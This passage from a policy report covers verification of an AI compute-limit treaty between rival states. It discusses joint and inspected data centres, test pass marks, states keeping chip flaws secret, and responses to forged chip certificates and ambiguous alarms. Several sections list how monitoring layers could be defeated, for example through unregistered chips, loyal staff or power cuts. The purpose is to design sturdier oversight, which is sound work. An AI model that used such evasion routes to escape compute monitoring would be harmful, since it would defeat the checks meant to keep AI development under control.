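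Belfield's objection is strong against a laboratory where rivals develop one model together. It is weaker against a site where each state keeps its own models locked away, and weaker still against foreign inspectors at national sites, because in both cases the states share a building but not technology.

### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The most detailed recent plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

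Several features are meant to prevent the host from taking over. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If it is technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and decryption would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These safeguards are relevant to rivals but hard to adapt for them. With only two members, either could block decryption or shut everything down. Splitting the stored model also gives no protection once the chips have decrypted it for use.

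The plan is not designed for rivals. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not allow it. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The model for this plan is Intelsat, which an American-led group of countries founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project, since the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial. Most of the world's countries joined Intelsat, but the Soviet Union stayed out during the Cold War and helped set up a competing network, Intersputnik. An agreement between rivals has to avoid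 that outcome.

Scher and colleagues object to joint development for another reason. They think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they want states to prevent its creation rather than cooperate on it. A shared laboratory would remove one motive for racing, but its members could still build something that none of them could control.

### Cost, delay and military use

The figures below are rough estimates for the million chips that each state declares. They are based on an assumed cost of $11 million per megawatt for new buildings, including power and cooling equipment.

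| Arrangement | Main cost for each state | Time before it could start | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sites with foreign staff | 3,000 inspectors abroad | Months | Privacy around every large site |
| Joint, third-country or matched sites | $11 billion for buildings, plus guards | Two to three years, or longer for secret models | Sole control of its chips |
| On-chip verification | $30 billion for new chips | Four to eight years | Secrets of chip design, and some details of its work |

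Building new sites looks cheaper and quicker than replacing every chip, but this comparison overstates their advantage, because matched sites would also need better chips to protect valuable models. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start now, but they know of no publicly available, robust solution to its security problems. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the technologies whose development must begin early.

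National sites with foreign staff are the most plausible choice for most commercial AI. They work with existing chips and buildings, and a state can end the arrangement without losing its compute. Governments can accept them for that reason, but for the same reason they cannot prevent a breakout. Third-country sites suit small, sensitive tasks such as rerunning samples, where a few hundred chips are enough and the site can stay disconnected from outside networks.

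Matched sites make the most sense for running models that anyone can download. The host can learn no secrets from these models, and each chip that runs them abroad is unavailable for a breakout at home. A message between Beijing and New York takes at least 0.11 seconds to make the round trip through optical fibre, a delay that most users of a text service would barely notice. A joint site is worth its difficulties mainly if the two states want to train a model that both will own.

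None of the four suits military AI. A military would not rely on chips that a rival could switch off, and it would not want the rival's staff to know where the chips are. Harack and colleagues instead suggest putting military data centres in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal the hardware at a shared facility, and the Prover would then move the container to a secret location. Sensors and signed messages would show that nobody had opened it.

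This idea again requires strong hardware, because nobody from the Verifier's side would be present. It would also let the Verifier search for the containers by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, because the time at which a container's sensors reacted could reveal its distance. Harack and colleagues propose shielding and less precise sensors in response, but call the whole scheme highly speculative. They suggest that states could allow only inference in the containers and keep all major training at large sites with known locations. A state preparing to leave the treaty would then have to expose its training centres to attack, while its military could keep using the models it already had.

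## Testing the system, introducing it and responding when it fails

Each state needs to know how often the system would fail before relying on it. Neither can accept its rival's word for this, so each has to run its own tests. It has to judge the results both as a Verifier concerned about missed violations and as a Prover concerned about leaked secrets and false accusations.

Baker and colleagues rated their verification mechanisms on how likely each was to quickly catch violations by a determined major government, and on false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up time and cost. They based those ratings on judgement, without testing the mechanisms. A treaty also needs pass marks for the tests, which the states should fix before testing starts because a government that badly wants the treaty may otherwise lower them afterwards.

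### Pass marks and how to test them

These marks would be plausible for the illustrative case:

| Failure | Pass mark | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | The system catches every known tactic at least 95% of the time | 59 staged violations for each tactic, with none missed |
| False alarm | Fewer than ten a year that need a visit, across 100 sites | 30 site-years without one |
| Leaked secret | Under 1 kilobyte a year beyond the agreed messages | Each state's experts try to extract a planted file and fail |

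If a tactic escaped detection 5% of the time, the system would have only a 4.8% chance of catching 59 attempts in a row, so catching all 59 is good evidence that the true miss rate is lower. If the system missed one, it would take 93 trials to provide similarly strong evidence. Each full-length imitation of the forbidden run would use about $14 million of compute at $2 per chip-hour, so 59 would cost more than $800 million. If the system can catch a run on its first day, the trials don't need to imitate the remaining 28 days. Fifty-nine one-day trials with 10,000 chips each would cost $28 million in total.

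The 95% detection rate has to apply to the tactic the system catches least often. If the system caught nine tactics 99% of the time and a tenth only 40% of the time, its average would be 93%, but a Prover would use the tenth.

The threshold for false alarms works out at one per site every ten years. A system that just missed it would average three false alarms in 30 site-years, with about a 5% chance of none. The states could collect 30 site-years of data from ten sites in three years. If the threshold for leaks were 1 megabyte a year, a 200 GB model would take at least 200,000 years to leak in full, but Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes could give away an algorithm.

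Independent attack teams should test the system with access to the full design, the source code and as many devices as they want to break. Aarne and Petrie would also let outside researchers obtain randomly selected devices. Each state's intelligence service would then attack the system in private, using methods it would never show the other side. Finally, both states would run the system in a working data centre for a year or more to see whether it keeps working through repairs, outages and heat. Staff would stage violations without telling the people monitoring the system. Using only public models in this trial would limit the damage from any leak.

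Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then bringing in the best attack teams, and only then manufacturing in quantity. Few teams are skilled enough to simulate an attack by a state, and their time would be wasted on a prototype that is about to change. Publishing the design also helps with testing. One expert described a hardware laboratory that does "90%" of its attack work on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their designers are more willing to fix them.

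### The flaw a state keeps for itself

An intelligence service that breaks the shared device can report the flaw or keep it. Let V be what its government would gain by using the flaw, L what it would lose if the rival used it, and q the chance that the rival has found it or will. If the state reports the flaw and the designers fix it, neither side gains anything. Keeping it is worth:

V − q·L

If V and L are both $10 billion and q is 20%, keeping the flaw secret is worth $8 billion, which no reward could match. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, according to Baker and colleagues.

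Governments already keep some security flaws secret so they can exploit them. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. The 2017 WannaCry attack then used the same flaw to disable computers around the world. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of discovering them, so Beijing would learn of a weakness in a Chinese chip about as early as anyone.

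A treaty could reduce the temptation in several ways:

- *Mixed attack teams.* Members from both states would see every finding at the same moment, so neither state could keep it.
- *More outside researchers.* The more people who study the device, the likelier it is that the rival will learn of the flaw too, which raises q. The programme should pay only for reports that reach both states on the same day.
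- *Scheduled changes.* Replacing keys and software regularly lowers V, because a flaw may stop working before a long run is finished.
- *Amnesty.* A state that reports a flaw in its own chips should get time to fix it without being treated as a suspect.

None of these rules can force a state to reveal a flaw that only its own service knows about. A rival's assurance that it found no flaws is therefore very weak evidence, and each state should assume that it has missed a flaw in at least one layer of the system.

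### When layers multiply assurance

Suppose three layers of checking each miss a violation 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons. All three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if there is a 10% chance that the Prover knows a weakness that defeats all three, the miss rate rises to 10.7%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to 10.1%. Halving that 10% chance instead would reduce it to 5.8%.

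| Shared weakness | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| Chips missing from the register | Heartbeats, workload certificates, and sensors at declared sites |
| One processor design in every monitoring device | Network taps, power sensors and enclosures |
| A corrupted trusted cluster | Analysis of both network traffic and power readings |
| A small, loyal group of staff | Whistleblowing, interviews and human informants |
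| A power cut | Heartbeats, meters and cameras |

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". That seems overstated for the three that rely on people, since the same few loyal engineers could defeat all three. The published credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list between 287 and 1,254 contributors, but fewer people may need to know about a forbidden run as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues also accept that chips that block forbidden work are only partly independent of other methods, because someone first has to find the factories and the older chips.

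Verification works better when it relies on people as well as devices. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so an attempt to defeat the hardware this way creates potential witnesses. A colluding manufacturer could skip the paperwork, but it would still need engineers, who would know about the change.

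The chances of evading each layer can be multiplied together only when the layers check for the same violation. If the system caught 99% of forbidden runs on declared chips but only 50% of those on hidden chips, a Prover would use hidden chips and face a 50% chance of being caught. The attack teams should therefore have one budget for defeating the whole system, as a real Prover would, instead of testing each layer separately.

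### Inspection first, new chips last

The states could begin with methods that already exist and add the others as they pass their tests.

| Stage | Possible timing | What the states add | What they can then relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First months | Counts, seals, resident inspectors and shutdown | Nothing |
| 2 | After one to four years | Power sensors, network taps and a trusted cluster | Shutdown of chips that these devices cover |
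| 3 | After six to eight years | Chips with built-in records | Some inspections and sensors |

In the first stage, chips that nobody can check should stay off. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off all one million chips would cost $48 million a day, so the states would want a milder option where possible, such as unplugging the fast cables between servers. An eight-chip server could still hold a 200 GB model and answer requests, but it would need about 100 years to complete the forbidden run by itself.

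Scher and colleagues also propose starting with inspectors and adding on-chip mechanisms later, because finer control would allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. Each new method should run alongside the old one for perhaps a year, because differences between their results would reveal faults in either one.

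For the last stage, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take about four more years to spread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks that between about 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing may stop being concentrated enough to support such controls. This matters less for two rivals that can each give orders to their own manufacturers, but it would make a secret factory harder to rule out.

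Progress so far suggests that even this schedule is optimistic. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated either of the two leading designs or tested them against physical attack. External devices are further along. Power sensors have been tested on real GPUs, though the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed still exists only in simulation.

Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Even the higher total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 accelerators and is under 2% of the $1 billion assumed earlier for a single state attack. No total for 2026 appears to be public. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still recommends that the US government speed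 up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

The pilots are also much easier than the real task. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, reports that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, plans to use cryptographic tracking and checks on users to assure Washington that nobody is misusing its American chips. A US official called this a pilot for a voluntary model. But G42 wants to keep buying the chips, so it has good reason to cooperate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test methods for later AI agreements. Those tests would be more realistic because smugglers would try to defeat the methods, though few smugglers have laboratories as capable as a state's.

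The treaty should therefore tie the last stage to passing the tests rather than to a date. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they already work.

### A class break in a million chips

Suppose the third stage is complete and a researcher finds a way to forge certificates from every accelerator of one type. The flaw is in the circuits, so no update can remove it.

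Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the million chips in the illustrative case would cost the $30 billion mentioned earlier. This overstates the loss if the chips are halfway through a five-year life, because they would have been due for replacement in two and a half years anyway, but it also leaves out the cost of installation and lost work.

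The delay may be worse than the cost. Redesigning the chip could take 18 months or more. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so making a million replacements at that rate would take at least another six months. The states would need an interim arrangement for about two years, and they have three main choices.

*New keys* help if someone has copied the old ones but can't easily copy the new ones. They would be no safer than the old ones if the flaw lets the Prover extract any key. If installing them took ten minutes per server, 100 joint teams could cover a million chips in about five weeks.

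*Closer inspection* means ignoring the certificates and relying on people and external devices. Inspectors should check the cables and power use, and the trusted cluster should rerun more samples. Opening more chips would be pointless if the attack works remotely and leaves no marks.

*Power-off* gives the most assurance about declared chips, but it costs about $17.5 billion a year for a million chips. After 21 months, the total would exceed the price of replacing them all.

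The best response would combine these. Certificates should stop counting as soon as both states know about the flaw. Sites with working sensors could stay on under closer inspection, while the others would lose their fast cables or their power. New chips should go first to the sites where the most chips can train together. The Verifier would also have to recheck old certificates, because the Prover may have known about the flaw for years. The Verifier can do this only if the states have kept the original power readings and network records.

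### An alarm at a military site

The second failure is harder to recognise. An offline military site has 10,000 declared accelerators. For three days, its power sensors have recorded a pattern typical of training, but the Prover's records describe a radar simulation. Either training or a simulation is plausible, and a forbidden run could already be 10% complete.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The deadlines here are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the run is real.

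| Step | Deadline after the alarm | What happens | Run completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 1 day | The Prover explains the readings | 14% |
| Focused investigation | 4 days | Inspectors read the counters and rerun more samples | 24% |
| More intrusive checks | 9 days | Tests reveal more than "match" or "no match" | 41% |
| Pause | Until the dispute ends | The suspect chips go off | 41% |
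| Partial penalty or suspension | 30 days into a refused pause | The Verifier drops some of its own obligations | Possibly 100% |

The first step needs a permanent place to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union had a joint commission for disputes of this kind from 1972, but it could be slow. The United States questioned a radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. States have to handle AI disputes much faster. US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

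Intrusive checks are especially difficult at a military site. Baker and colleagues suggest letting more people examine the declared work, starting with the Prover's own staff and perhaps ending with the Verifier reading the code. A military would probably refuse to show the Verifier its code, so the treaty should let the military switch off the suspect chips instead. Keeping 10,000 chips off for 30 days would cost about $14 million.

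A hostile Verifier could misuse this rule to disable military computers during a crisis. To discourage that, the treaty could require the accuser to switch off an equal number of its own chips, and it could limit how many pauses a state may demand each year. The pause should also cover only the chips that triggered the alarm.

Some alarms will never be resolved. If each one left a tenth of a run unexplained, ten could hide a whole run. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability. For example, the states could subtract unexplained work from the Prover's allowance for the following year. A government could show good faith by reporting a company for a violation at a commercial site, but at a military site the government itself is responsible.

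If the Prover refuses both the checks and the pause, the Verifier may suspend its own compliance. It should stop observing the compute limit before it stops allowing inspections. Russia did the reverse with New START in 2023, when it stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the limits. If inspections continued without the limits, each state could at least see how fast the other was moving, and the limits would be easier to restore.
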